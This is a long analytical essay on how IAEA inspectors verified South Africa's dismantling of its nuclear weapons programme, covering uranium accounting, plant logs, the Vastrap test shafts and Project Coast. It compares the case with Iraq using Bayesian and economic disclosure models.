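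| Dismantling of the demonstration device and early experimental devices | Never kept, apart from records of the HEU | What happened to their other parts |

The surviving records mostly cover what South Africa valued at the time. HEU was scarce, expensive and dangerous, so staff at Circle weighed it to the nearest tenth of a gram when it left the vault in the morning and again when it came back in the evening. Natural and depleted uranium cannot fuel a gun-type bomb, and both the AEC and Armscor treated them as ordinary metal not worth recording. Inspectors benefited from accounts South Africa had kept for its own reasons, years before anyone thought of proving disarmament.

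The log books are a partial exception. Armscor's engineers were strict about quality and safety, so they needed a history of each device while it was in service. But Kelley says that Circle deliberately kept a complete set of manufacturing documents for each one, from its construction to its destruction, to give outsiders tangible evidence of the programme. Workers in the same organisation had broken up a floor so that the government could deny everything, but whoever saved the log books must have thought that the government might one day need to prove the programme had existed.

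The destruction of software is the least certain entry in the table. South African officials told the IAEA that they had made the specialised testing computers useless by destroying the programs that ran on them. Kelley writes that the Circle engineers who handled the dismantling concentrated on mechanical work and gave little or no attention to computers or codes. They also spent little time on the records at the AEC, which Armscor did not control. The two accounts may concern different programs, because scientists had written both codes to calculate how a bomb would behave and software to test its parts. Nobody seems to have kept a list of the copies and which of them had been destroyed.

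The inspectors' own records survived less well than South Africa's. The IAEA wanted to keep control of its findings, so its team members handed in all their notes and photographs, and the agency did not share the details with member states. Offices moved and people retired, and by 2004, Kelley reports, staff could find almost none of the daily records. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Anyone rechecking the inspectors' work now has to rely largely on published summaries and participants' memories.

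### Suspicion at home

The ANC had the strongest reason to care whether the account was true, because it expected to govern the country after the first democratic election. In late 1992 it alleged that the government might be hiding weapon-grade uranium from the IAEA. At a press conference that December, it said that continued secrecy would amount to holding the country hostage to a nuclear threat. It also worried that the outgoing government would sell the HEU abroad before the vote. Foreign news reports suggested that an ANC government might sell HEU to Cuba or the Palestine Liberation Organization. The ANC dismissed these reports as mischief by the state's intelligence services.

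De Klerk's speech did not settle these doubts. When asked why earlier official statements had been less than candid, he described them as neither lies nor the full truth. The ANC also questioned the cost. The government said it had spent 700 to 800 million rand on the weapons over the life of the programme, but the AEC's budget had reached 980 million rand in a single year. Foreign Affairs found the ANC's doubts justified and argued that the AEC could not have spent all this money on peaceful work.

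The comparison raises the possibility that the government hid a larger programme but does not prove it. The AEC was also running a research reactor and had built a much bigger enrichment plant to fuel the Koeberg nuclear power station, and this work would have cost a great deal. A full set of budget papers might have settled the argument. Without them, the ANC had to choose between trusting a government it had fought for decades and waiting for the IAEA.

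About ten years after the speech, when commentators were urging Iraq to follow South Africa's example, the archivist Verne Harris complained on ZNetwork that very little about the programme was public. South Africa had never published what it told the IAEA, and former staff believed that their secrecy pledges still bound them. Officials turned researchers away by saying that they had already answered the important questions, that more disclosure would help other countries build bombs, and that most of the documents no longer existed.

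Harris rejected these answers. Ten major questions were still open, including whether foreign governments had knowingly supplied technology and whether the white government had disarmed because it feared leaving bombs to a black government. Harris accepted that weapon designs should stay secret but argued that answering such questions would not help anyone make a weapon. Researchers had also found traces of documents that were supposed to be gone. Harris wanted the government to publish a thorough account of the destruction and an audit of what had survived.

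Asking for a list of destroyed files is a modest request, since the list need not reveal their contents. It would let a reader distinguish files that were shredded from files that never existed or are still in a cabinet. The IAEA could do without such a list because its main concern was uranium, which it could weigh. Citizens who wanted to know what their government had done had no comparable physical evidence.

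### Project Coast

South Africa closed its chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in the same period, and no international inspectors verified that it was gone. The programme began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, and worked partly through front companies. South Africa had ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975, but that treaty has no inspectorate. The country ended its chemical work before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, and that treaty's inspectorate started operating in 1997.

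The military says it dumped stocks of drugs and incapacitating chemicals from an aircraft into the sea off the Cape coast in January 1993. The stocks included ecstasy and methaqualone, a sedative widely abused in South Africa under the name Mandrax. The evidence was the military's own paperwork and the word of people connected with the operation. People have disputed ever since whether everything listed in the paperwork was dumped.

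In January 1997 police arrested Basson in Pretoria on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy. The investigation uncovered trunks of Project Coast documents that the military had supposedly destroyed. The arrest raised the question of whether some of the drugs had never reached the sea, but did not settle it. Basson denied wrongdoing, and in 2002 a court acquitted him of all the charges it tried. The trunks, however, showed that the official account of the documents was wrong, whatever had happened to the chemicals.

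Those surviving papers helped the public learn more about Project Coast than the government had intended. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, held hearings on Project Coast in 1998. The commission chose not to examine the nuclear programme in the same way, as Harris pointed out on ZNetwork.

The dumping at sea shows that a destruction record may prove little when only insiders can vouch for it. The people who signed or supported the record belonged to the organisation whose conduct was in question, and some of the stock had a high street value, so anyone with access had a motive to keep some back. The insiders may have told the truth, but nobody independent had counted the drums beforehand, and the certificate would have looked the same if a few had been missing from the load.

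De Klerk chose Mouton as auditor and received the reports, so Mouton was also, in a sense, an insider. The HEU record was stronger, but Mouton's independence had little to do with that. Armscor and the AEC had each kept accounts of the same metal, so a false entry in one set of books would have needed a matching entry in the other. The metal was also still in a vault at Pelindaba, where inspectors could measure it. If the chemicals went into the sea, they left nothing to measure, like the agents Iraq had poured into the ground.

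## How did inspectors check South Africa's nuclear claim?

In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa had declared all of its nuclear material and facilities. From November 1991 until March 1993, inspectors tried to verify a large stock of highly enriched uranium while the government hid what most of it had been for.

### The check before the announcement

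A team of senior inspectors held five meetings with South African officials between December 1991 and August 1992. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the AEC first offered the operating records of the pilot enrichment plant, which had made all the country's HEU. When the team replied that this was not enough, the AEC added accounts for both of its enrichment plants, figures on electricity use, the history of uranium transfers between plants, and its own past calculations of missing material. It withheld the shipping papers for imported uranium to protect its suppliers.

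The team also visited two places used in the bomb programme, and officials gave an innocent explanation for each. One was Building 5000, an abandoned building at Pelindaba where scientists had once produced a chain reaction in bomb uranium. Officials said that a disbanded reactor group had run general-purpose experiments there, which was true but left out their purpose. Kelley reports that scientists had stacked uranium plates into a 35 kg sphere in the building to test the computer codes they were using to design the bomb.

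At Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, the team found a corrugated metal building, about 20 metres wide, that covered a shaft for an underground nuclear test. Officials said the air force used the building as a store and workshop, and Kelley recalls that a stand for draining engine oil hid the shaft's opening. Kelley dates the first visit to 1993, but the IAEA had already described the building in its September 1992 report.

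In that report the IAEA found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device at Vastrap. This was accurate, because South Africa never exploded one there, but the report gave no hint that the country had prepared to test one. The agency also found no evidence that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. South Africa had left its bomb factory off the list, but it could defend the omission because workers had cleaned out the factory before the safeguards agreement took effect. The inspectors had asked whether any uranium was missing, and a government could answer that honestly while lying about almost everything else.

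In the PNNL conversations, Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalled that inspectors had noticed before de Klerk confessed that South Africa had far too much HEU for its one research reactor. Perricos was relieved by the confession, because otherwise the agency would have had to raise the matter itself. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that the reactor needed about 3.6 kg of U-235 a year at its normal power, and that South Africa's HEU contained about 662 kg. At that rate, the supply would have lasted more than 180 years.

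### Counting U-235

According to the 1992 report, the team's totals for the U-235 entering and leaving each enrichment plant did not match. The IAEA called this an "apparent discrepancy" and did not publish its size.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent U-235. An enrichment plant only separates the uranium it receives into a small stream richer in U-235, called the product, and a large stream poorer in it, called the tails. All the U-235 that goes in must end up in the product, in the tails or stuck inside the plant. Inspectors can therefore calculate how much U-235 the plant should have put into HEU and compare that with the HEU in the vault. If the vault holds less, the owner may have hidden some.

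Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, did this calculation publicly. The AEC had disclosed that its tails contained 0.456 per cent U-235 on average, but not how much they weighed. Cochran obtained a figure of 370,643 kg from other sources. Working backwards from the AEC's published numbers gave about 367,000 kg, so his figure was probably right.

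Each kilogram of tails had given up the difference between 0.711 and 0.456 per cent. In total, the plant had stripped out

$$370{,}643 \times (0.00711 - 0.00456) \approx 945 \text{ kg}$$

of U-235. Not all of this went into bombs. Some went into reactor fuel, and the plant produced tails while it was starting up, before any product came out. After allowing for both, Cochran estimated that about 758 kg of U-235 should have ended up in HEU available for weapons.

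That estimate was only as good as the figure of 0.456 per cent. The AEC put the uncertainty in it at 0.071 percentage points. This was one standard deviation, which means that the true value had roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within that distance of the estimate. Applied to all the tails, the uncertainty comes to

$$370{,}643 \times 0.00071 \approx 263 \text{ kg}$$

of U-235. Each South African bomb contained roughly 50 kg, so one standard deviation was worth about five bombs. Two standard deviations, the usual margin for 95 per cent confidence, were worth about ten, and South Africa said it had built six. (Cochran's abstract gives 256 kg for two standard deviations, but the arithmetic supports the 526 kg in the text.)

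The error was so large because the tails held most of the country's separated U-235. Multiplying their weight by 0.456 per cent gives about 1,690 kg of U-235, more than twice the amount in the HEU. Stumpf (1995), who ran the AEC, gave the same reason for why the check had been so hard. Even if the AEC measured its HEU almost perfectly, it could still be unable to show that it had declared all its HEU.

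The gap was smaller than the uncertainty. The AEC said publicly that 526 kg was more than five times the gap, which puts the gap below 105 kg. Cochran guessed that it was above 88 kg, because otherwise officials would have said "six times", but acknowledged that it could be lower. A gap of around 100 kg would be enough for two bombs.

Honest mistakes could easily explain a gap that size, but so could a hidden stock. If the gap was 96 kg, the middle of Cochran's range, then two standard deviations either way would run from 622 kg missing to a surplus of 430 kg. Cochran warned that measuring the enrichment tails properly could widen the gap as easily as narrow it.

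### Why nobody had measured the tails properly

This uncertainty arose because the plant's managers had treated the tails as nearly worthless. They tracked enriched uranium by methods that the IAEA considered up to the standard of the time, but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of depleted uranium. South Africa's destruction of documents in March 1993 was not the cause, because the IAEA had reported the discrepancy six months earlier.

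The way workers stored the tails made checking even harder. According to Cochran, they filled each cylinder in layers, typically five or six, and the U-235 content varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the life of the plant. A sample from one layer might therefore be a poor guide to the rest. Stumpf confirmed that nobody had mixed the contents to make them uniform. Cochran and Stumpf disagree on the number of cylinders, with Cochran giving about 600 and Stumpf more than 270.

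More uranium was stuck in the plant. The managers had lacked suitable instruments to measure it and had been unwilling to stop production to drain the equipment. The AEC had calculated its missing material every year, mainly as part of its financial audits, and gave the results to the inspectors. The team left these results out of its evaluation because they were too uncertain.

Indifference to waste is a simpler explanation for the bad accounts than deliberate concealment, and it also fits the AEC's failure to record natural and depleted uranium elsewhere. Bad accounts can be used to hide material, but that is unlikely here because the managers would have had to start preparing for inspections in the 1970s, when the government was refusing to let inspectors into the plant.

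The tails still existed, so anyone with enough time and the right equipment could measure them. South Africa had offered to do so, and Cochran suggested that the United States accept the offer. But the measurements would take years, and the IAEA's member states wanted an answer sooner.

### Fifteen years of plant logs

The pilot plant's daily records gave inspectors a way to check the HEU without relying so heavily on the tails. An enrichment plant passes uranium through a long chain of stages, each of which slightly raises the share of U-235. If inspectors know which stages were running, for how long and on what feed, they can work out how much HEU the plant could have made. According to Forden (2018), in *Designing Denuclearization Regimes*, the agency gave up trying to balance the uranium for the whole country and concentrated on this plant's logs.

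The inspectors compared registers of feed and product with records of electricity use, operating conditions and the availability of each stage. They checked a random selection for consistency and closely studied the periods when production had risen or fallen. In the PNNL conversations, an inspector identified only as Rich remembered reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators.

Stoppages needed particular attention. The AEC said that it had produced no enriched uranium between August 1979 and July 1981. According to Stumpf, the uranium gas had reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and the damage kept the plant shut until April 1980. It then ran for another 15 months before yielding any HEU. (Kelley gives a different cause, that impurities in locally made uranium gas had clogged the equipment.)

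An owner could use a delay like this to hide production by claiming that the plant took longer to recover than it did. Cochran's figures imply that the plant made an average of 7.7 kg of 90 per cent HEU a month for weapons. At that rate, 15 undeclared months would have produced about 115 kg, enough for two bombs. There is no evidence that South Africa did this, but the calculation shows why inspectors needed more than a total for the plant's whole lifetime.

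Cochran did not have the logs that the inspectors could read, so he had to guess how much of each start-up was spent filling the plant with uranium and how much was spent fixing problems. In its second report, in September 1993, the IAEA said that it had re-examined specific periods of operation and the shutdowns between them. The AEC had also supplied technical reports on chemical losses, which were specific to this plant's mixture of gases and building materials and had affected its output.

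The inspectors were lucky to have the logs. Safeguards agreements require countries to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. If the AEC had kept only the last five years of logs, the inspectors who arrived in November 1991 would have had records for about a third of the months in which the plant made HEU.

This work, which Stumpf said took 21 months, substantially reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA concluded that the remaining difference was within the normal uncertainty for such data, and that the amount of HEU the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. But the agency did not publish the size of the discrepancy before or after this work, so outsiders could not judge how closely the figures matched.

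### Were the logs genuine?

The new method would not have worked if the AEC had written the logs in 1991 to fit its declaration. South Africa would not let inspectors take the full records out of the country, but gave them some original pages as samples. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos said that the FBI and agencies from several other countries examined the ink and paper to estimate when the pages were written, and that all of them concluded the dates were right.

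Rich had never doubted the records. After reading them for a while, Rich began to recognise the individual operators who had filled them in by their habits, and did not think anybody could fake those habits.

Dating the ink can expose a recent forgery, but it cannot show that an operator in 1983 wrote down the true figure. Although a false entry from that time is hard to rule out completely, it would have had to agree with the electricity records, the feed register and everything else inspectors compared. It would also have misled the engineers who needed the logs to run the plant, and the government had little reason to falsify logs it had no plans to show anyone. Old ink and consistent detail together are therefore much stronger evidence than either alone.

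The account of the ink tests comes from the inspectors' memories. The IAEA mentioned in 1993 that it had received specimens of original records but did not describe any tests on them.

### Matching parts to log books

Two members of the IAEA's team were working on the uranium at Pelindaba when de Klerk made his announcement on 24 March 1993. They toured some of the bomb facilities the next day. Teams of about a dozen people followed in April, June and August. These teams had to check the weapons as well as the uranium. Perricos recalled that the agency had never seen a nuclear weapon and had to work out how to do this.

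South Africa allowed these visits voluntarily but, according to Kelley, set two conditions. Inspectors could not investigate its foreign suppliers, because sanctions had made their trade illegal and people might face prosecution. The inspectors also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs.

To check the hardware, an inspector could look up the number on a surviving bomb part in the log books. But the log books also contained design information, so South Africa would show them only to Perricos and one expert from a country that already had nuclear weapons. They were also in Afrikaans, which Perricos could not read, so Blix gave permission to bring in a Norwegian colleague who had lived in Mol, in Dutch-speaking Belgium, and could follow the text. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos remembered spending about four days in a vault, checking papers against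 one another.

The numbers matched. The IAEA also compared the log books with the handwritten lists workers made when they took the bombs apart. This was good evidence that the surviving parts came from the bombs South Africa had described. It could not rule out an eighth bomb whose log book South Africa had hidden or burned.

The evidence against an eighth bomb came mainly from the uranium. South Africa had only one plant that made HEU, so the plant's possible output limited the number of bombs. Inspectors also audited the transfers between the AEC and Armscor and concluded that all the HEU sent to the weapons programme had come back. A secret bomb would have required secret HEU, and inspectors could rule out much smaller amounts of it using the plant logs than using the tails.

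Where South Africa had kept no records, inspectors had to accept weaker evidence. They had to rely partly on what South African officials told them about the non-nuclear parts of the demonstration device and the early experimental devices. They could check the natural and depleted uranium metal that had returned to the AEC, but not how much had left. The IAEA therefore said that "all" of the HEU had come back, but only that nothing suggested "substantial amounts" of natural and depleted uranium were missing.

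The uranium records did have a gap. At Somchem, an arms plant near Cape Town, inspectors discovered that engineers had been studying depleted uranium for use in armour-piercing weapons. The AEC had been casting the metal for them. Kelley recalls that the discovery surprised the foreign ministry and embarrassed the inspectors' guide from Armscor, neither of whom had known about the work.

### The workshop that inspectors did not see

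The IAEA thanked South Africa for arranging access to every facility its team had asked to visit. Kelley remembers an exception at Somchem, where the managers were not ready when the inspectors arrived and showed them a publicity film in a conference room. In part of the film, machines wound fibre into tubes for missile bodies. The same technique can make rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium far more efficiently than South Africa's pilot plant did.

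The inspectors asked to see the workshop. The managers left the room and came back with a foreign ministry official, and the request was refused on the grounds that centrifuges fell outside the investigation.

Kelley considers this a serious missed opportunity. The centrifuge programme's equipment and documents later disappeared, and many South Africans went on to work with the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to other countries. The agency knew about the programme. Its 1992 report described centrifuge laboratories at Pelindaba, mentioned carbon-fibre rotors and recorded South Africa's statement that it had abandoned the work in 1991. But the agency apparently did not trace the rotors to the factory that made them.

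Converting equipment to civilian use also left problems. In Iraq the IAEA destroyed equipment from the nuclear programme, but in South Africa it let much of the equipment go to other factories, and inspectors later had to check that the new owners were using it peacefully. In September 1993 the agency said it had found no sign that South Africa had kept any sensitive components without making them useless or converting them to peaceful work. But Kelley reports that a press used to make heavy metal parts for the bombs had also made magnets suitable for uranium centrifuges, and that the Circle factory was still pressing such magnets in 1993. If so, some of the supposedly peaceful work was closer to nuclear work than the agency's conclusion suggested.

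The finding that the six bombs were gone still holds, since these failures concern the ability to make nuclear material in future. That ability is much harder to destroy than a bomb because it consists of ordinary machines and people's skills.

### Filling the test shafts

South Africa had dismantled its bombs without outsiders present, but it destroyed its test site under supervision. According to Kelley, the two shafts at Vastrap were 391 and 215 metres deep, and each was just under a metre wide. (Cochran mentions a third, which South Africa abandoned because of the geology. The IAEA counted only two.)

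The agency and the government first agreed that the shafts would count as useless if restoring them was more difficult or expensive than building new ones. This standard is close to the cost test in the team's definition of destruction for bomb parts, and it meant that nobody needed to remove every trace of the shafts. A shaft filled with concrete is easy to recognise, but digging it out would be pointless if drilling another is cheaper.

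Armscor drew up a plan that included suggestions from the inspectors and began work in June 1993. After some practical difficulties, workers finished the job between 26 and 30 July while inspectors watched. They filled the shafts with sand and cast reinforced concrete plugs at several depths. Kelley reports that trucks had to bring the sand from Upington because the site, though full of dunes, lay in a nature reserve. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos recalled that the air force had trouble finding the site because it had the wrong coordinates.

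While the concrete cover over the deeper shaft was still wet, birds and rodents ran across it and left tracks. Kelley compares the tracks to the seals the IAEA puts on containers of nuclear material, because anyone who secretly replaced the cover would have changed the pattern.

Nobody can copy or move a shaft, so once inspectors had seen workers fill both shafts, the only remaining doubt was whether South Africa had dug others elsewhere.

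### Burning the evidence

The log books were evidence that South Africa had told the truth, but they could also help somebody build a bomb. So the IAEA's team had advised keeping the archive records for only three more months.

In the PNNL conversations, Perricos said that the inspectors and South Africans then took the records into the desert on big trucks and burned them. He thought that anyone who kept the papers would be ready to build the weapons again. South Africa said that it had never allowed copies, for its own security, but Perricos acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

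Burning the records made it harder to rebuild the bombs, but it also prevented anyone from repeating the check. Keeping a list of part numbers without dimensions might have been a reasonable compromise. A bomb designer would have learned very little from it, and later investigators could have used it to see what the inspectors had compared.

Secrecy also limited what the inspectors could tell one another. Kelley, an American, had to keep weapon designs from the rest of the IAEA, and gave Blix a statement of findings that left out the details. Some colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons still pressed aggressively for design information. A Russian specialist helped with some of the assessment in June. The agency therefore had to accept an important part of its conclusion on the word of one or two people.

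After the fire, the inspectors' notes were the main record of the weapons check. Perricos recalled that the notes went into the Director General's safe and seemed to have passed from one head of the agency to the next, but he did not know what had become of them. The agency may have lost them, as it did the daily records.

No government had a second copy of the records. When Kelley sent the American ambassador in Vienna a short note saying that the work was going well, the mission returned it with a reminder not to write about the subject. This secrecy protected the inspectors' independence and South Africa's secrets, but it also meant that the evidence could be lost if one organisation filed it badly.

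### What the IAEA concluded, and when

In September 1993 the IAEA said that its findings were "consistent with the declared scope" of the weapons programme, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the HEU figures fitted what the plant could have made. It had no information suggesting that undeclared facilities existed, but it never said it had proved that South Africa's account was complete. The discrepancy at the larger enrichment plant was still unresolved. The agency had given it lower priority because South Africa had designed that plant to make reactor fuel.

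The language was nearly as cautious as a year earlier, when officials were still hiding a test shaft under an oil stand, but the evidence was much better. Inspectors had now made 22 trips to South Africa, read thousands of plant records, examined bomb parts and questioned the people who had built them. Forden calls the result a "technically coherent picture", an account of the whole programme that inspectors accept because many separate pieces of evidence support it and nothing significant contradicts it. By this standard, a few missing records need not discredit the account. But inspectors must still judge which contradictions are significant, and the standard works only if they have looked hard for contradictions.

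Measuring the leftover uranium took far longer. Thousands of waste drums stood on a hill at Pelindaba, and inspectors had to reach the ones at the back to take a random sample. Perricos remembered cobras and pythons among the drums. Forden writes that verifying the complete uranium balance took "at least 13 years", until engineers had developed a machine that could measure the drums on an industrial scale. Elsewhere in the same article he says it took 18 years.

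The longer figure roughly fits the date of the IAEA's overall conclusion. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the agency's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries where it had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, though a footnote on the same page refers to the statement for 2011. Old waste was one reason for the wait. Another was that the group included only countries that had also accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider powers, and South Africa did not adopt one until 2002. The IAEA's member states had accepted the agency's findings in September 1993, many years before anyone finished measuring the drums.

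## Why was South Africa believed and Iraq not?

Both governments' claims to have got rid of their weapons turned out to be largely true. Yet the IAEA accepted South Africa's account within six months of de Klerk's speech, while Iraq failed for more than a decade to convince UN inspectors that its chemical and biological weapons were gone. The difference must therefore come from the evidence, the people judging it, or both.

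### How far evidence should lower suspicion

Evidence should reassure an inspector only if an honest owner would be more likely to produce it than a cheat. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise. If *s* is the inspector's suspicion that the owner has kept weapons, then after a new piece of evidence it should become

$$\frac{s \times c}{s \times c + (1 - s) \times h}$$

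where *c* is the chance that a cheat would produce the evidence and *h* is the chance that an honest owner would. The table applies the formula to an inspector who starts with a suspicion of 50 per cent and to one who starts at 90 per cent. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for Iraq or South Africa.

| Evidence | Chance if honest | Chance if cheating | Suspicion, starting at 50% | Suspicion, starting at 90% |
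|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim to have destroyed everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| A search that finds nothing | 100% | 60% | 37.5% | 84% |
| Records that are hard to fake | 95% | 5% | 5% | 32% |

Honest owners and cheats would both claim to have destroyed everything, so the claim doesn't help tell them apart. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a paper on the economics of information, Milgrom calls this kind of signal "neutral".

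The search in the table has a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden stock if there is one. An inspector who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that a stock was hidden would need six failed searches to lower that estimate below 5 per cent. Each search would also need an independent 40 per cent chance of finding the stock, and visiting more warehouses does little good if the stock is on a farm. Records that 95 per cent of honest owners could produce, but only 5 per cent of cheats could fake, would lower the estimate almost as far in one step.

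The last column shows the effect of a bad reputation. An inspector who starts out 90 per cent suspicious is still 32 per cent suspicious after seeing the same records, which is far too high when the weapon could be anthrax. An owner who has often lied may also be better at faking records. If that owner had a 25 per cent chance of faking them, the inspector's suspicion would fall only to 70 per cent.

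Even excellent records may cover only the weapons the owner declared. Suppose the initial 50 per cent suspicion combines a 30 per cent chance that the owner kept some declared weapons with a 20 per cent chance that it destroyed those but has others it never declared. An owner with undeclared weapons can still produce genuine records for the declared ones. After seeing such records, the inspector should put the chance that the owner kept declared weapons at about 2 per cent and the chance that it has undeclared ones at 28 per cent, which makes the total 30 per cent instead of 5. To lower it further, the inspector needs evidence of the most the owner could have made, as South Africa's plant logs provided for HEU.

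### When a missing record looks like guilt

Inspectors also have to decide what to conclude when an owner produces no records. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. The buyer should also assume that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. So a seller with any apples does best to state the exact number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can hide information but not falsify it. Buyers who can tell that something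 is missing should respond with "extreme skepticism".

UNSCOM treated Iraq's missing records in much this way. In its January 1999 report, it listed the most important questions. If Iraq could not answer them, UNSCOM wrote, this would point to "more ominous explanations" for the other gaps in Iraq's account. A missing record about one weapon could therefore increase suspicion about others.

The apple argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of Dye's answers was that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and found that managers with good news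 would publish it, while those with bad news would keep quiet and hope that investors think they have no news.

By the same formula, if 95 per cent of cheats but only 5 per cent of honest owners would fail to produce records, a failure should raise an inspector's suspicion from 50 to 95 per cent. If half of all honest owners had lost their records, it should rise only to 66 per cent. Iraq and UNSCOM were in effect arguing about how many honest governments would have lost such records.

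The economic models don't fit Iraq perfectly, because Iraq could lie as well as stay silent, and nobody could count the anthrax later. Iraq's failure to keep a full log of the destruction was strong evidence that it had planned to deceive inspectors in 1991, but much weaker evidence that it still had weapons in 2003.

### Why a state might withhold proof

An unarmed state may also choose to keep its enemies unsure whether it has weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small country that a big power might attack. The small country decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Some leaders of the big power would attack whatever the inspectors found, some would never attack, and others are opportunists, who would attack an unarmed country but usually not an armed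 one.

An unarmed country that admits inspectors exposes itself to the opportunists. An armed country also has a reason to refuse inspectors, because a leader who reveals weapons may look like someone who would share them with terrorists, and even an opportunist might attack to prevent that. Since both countries have reasons to refuse, the big power can't treat a refusal as a confession, and the apple argument fails.

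Baliga and Sjöström find that this ambiguity can benefit both sides. If doubt about its weapons already gives a small country some protection, it has less reason to buy them, whereas compulsory inspections could push it into arming. But a big power that doesn't know whether the small country is armed will sometimes start a war it would have avoided had it known.

They cite Saddam as an example, writing that he appears to have chosen ambiguity both when he had banned weapons and when he did not. Their model explains why a leader might do this, but it is not evidence that Saddam did. Kelley rejects the idea, pointing out that Iraq's office for dealing with inspectors insisted that all nuclear work had stopped after 1991 and offered to help prove it. The captured Iraqi records also gave the theory little support.

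### Comparing the two countries

South Africa's greatest advantage was its plant logs, which were hard to fake. Iraq had nothing comparable for anthrax or VX.

Differences within each country suggest that such records mattered regardless of who made the claim. UNSCOM used the supplier's records to help account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles. It could never verify Iraq's account of its biological weapons, although the same government, with the same history of lying, had made both declarations. Inspectors accepted South Africa's account of its bombs, but people still dispute what happened to the drugs and chemicals from Project Coast.

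Offering access also helped South Africa. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos recalled a letter from the government promising access "anytime, anyplace to anyone", and said that the more transparent a country was, the more inspectors could accept. The inspectors may therefore have tolerated gaps that they would have pursued in Iraq. This is sensible if a cheat would have been unlikely to offer such access, but it is also risky, because an owner who has hidden something well can offer access with little fear of discovery.

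Access alone was not enough for Iraq to be believed. By January 2003 Iraq had let inspectors visit every site they chose, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003), but Blix told the Security Council that "it is not enough to open doors" (PBS, 2003). Most of those visits, like the failed search in the table, lowered suspicion a little each time but could not show what had happened to the anthrax in 1991.

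Access to commercial records was more useful. In early 2003 Iraq let the IAEA's nuclear inspectors search trading companies that had handled military imports. Kelley says a French-led team copied each company's hard drive twice and gave one copy to Iraq under seal. The team also computed a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change to the data. The records cleared every purchase that the press had reported as suspicious. The aluminium tubes that the United States had linked to uranium centrifuges were for rockets, and the ring magnets were for loudspeakers.

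Both governments deceived inspectors, but in different ways. South Africa gave misleading explanations for about 16 months and then made one large confession. Kelley reports that everything it later declared about its weapons work was true, as far as anyone could determine. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was only a few paragraphs long, and inspectors disproved it within weeks. Iraq then confessed piece by piece, which left it facing what Braut-Hegghammer calls the cheater's dilemma.

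South Africa also had a believable reason to disarm, because de Klerk wanted to end its isolation. In a speech published by the United Nations, Blix said that South Africa had decided on its own to give up its bombs and had welcomed inspection, while Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament even in 2003. Iraq still feared Iran and had disarmed under orders. But motive is weaker evidence than records, because observers can usually think of a motive for cheating too, as the ANC did in South Africa's case.

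The coming change of government probably made South Africa's claim more credible. De Klerk's officials could expect their opponents to take over the laboratories, the vaults and any remaining files, so a hidden bomb would have been hard to keep secret for long. The ANC took office only in 1994, after the IAEA had reported its findings, so only the expectation of a handover could have influenced the agency. Saddam's officials had no reason to expect a rival to read their files soon. This is an inference from the timing, and no inspector seems to have relied on it.

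The inspectors' legal powers did little to make the claims believable. Kelley estimates that the IAEA's team spent about 3,000 person-days in the field in Iraq between 1991 and 1995, with the right to go anywhere at any time. Investigating South Africa's weapons took about 30 person-days, although checking its uranium took hundreds more. South Africa could refuse requests and put some subjects off limits. Strong powers helped inspectors uncover what Iraq was hiding, but because Iraq had to cooperate, its cooperation revealed little about its intentions. A voluntary invitation is more informative because a government that is cheating might be reluctant to offer one.

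### A technically coherent picture

Inspectors did eventually believe Iraq about nuclear weapons, by the standard Forden proposes. The phrase "technically coherent picture", which Forden applies to both countries, comes from the IAEA's description of what it had learned about Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had built a bomb, and the Iraq Survey Group's later findings supported the agency's work.

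Forden suggests that inspectors might test such a picture by comparing a plant's production records with its shipments to the bomb factory, or by using the size of a casting mould to estimate how much uranium went into each bomb. They might also check whether experts had been absent from a known plant for long periods, which could mean that they were working at a secret one. Physics and engineering connect these details, so a liar has to keep many of them consistent. Forden thinks this would probably be impossible if inspectors checked enough of them, and notes that such inconsistencies exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme.

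This is a more practical test than a full material balance, which Forden does not expect inspectors to complete in time to be politically useful. It is also stricter than some analysts' proposal to dismantle the known facilities and then have foreign scientists work alongside the former weapons scientists. Forden objects that each day of such work would count as an endorsement of the country's cooperation, without evidence that it had no secret facilities.

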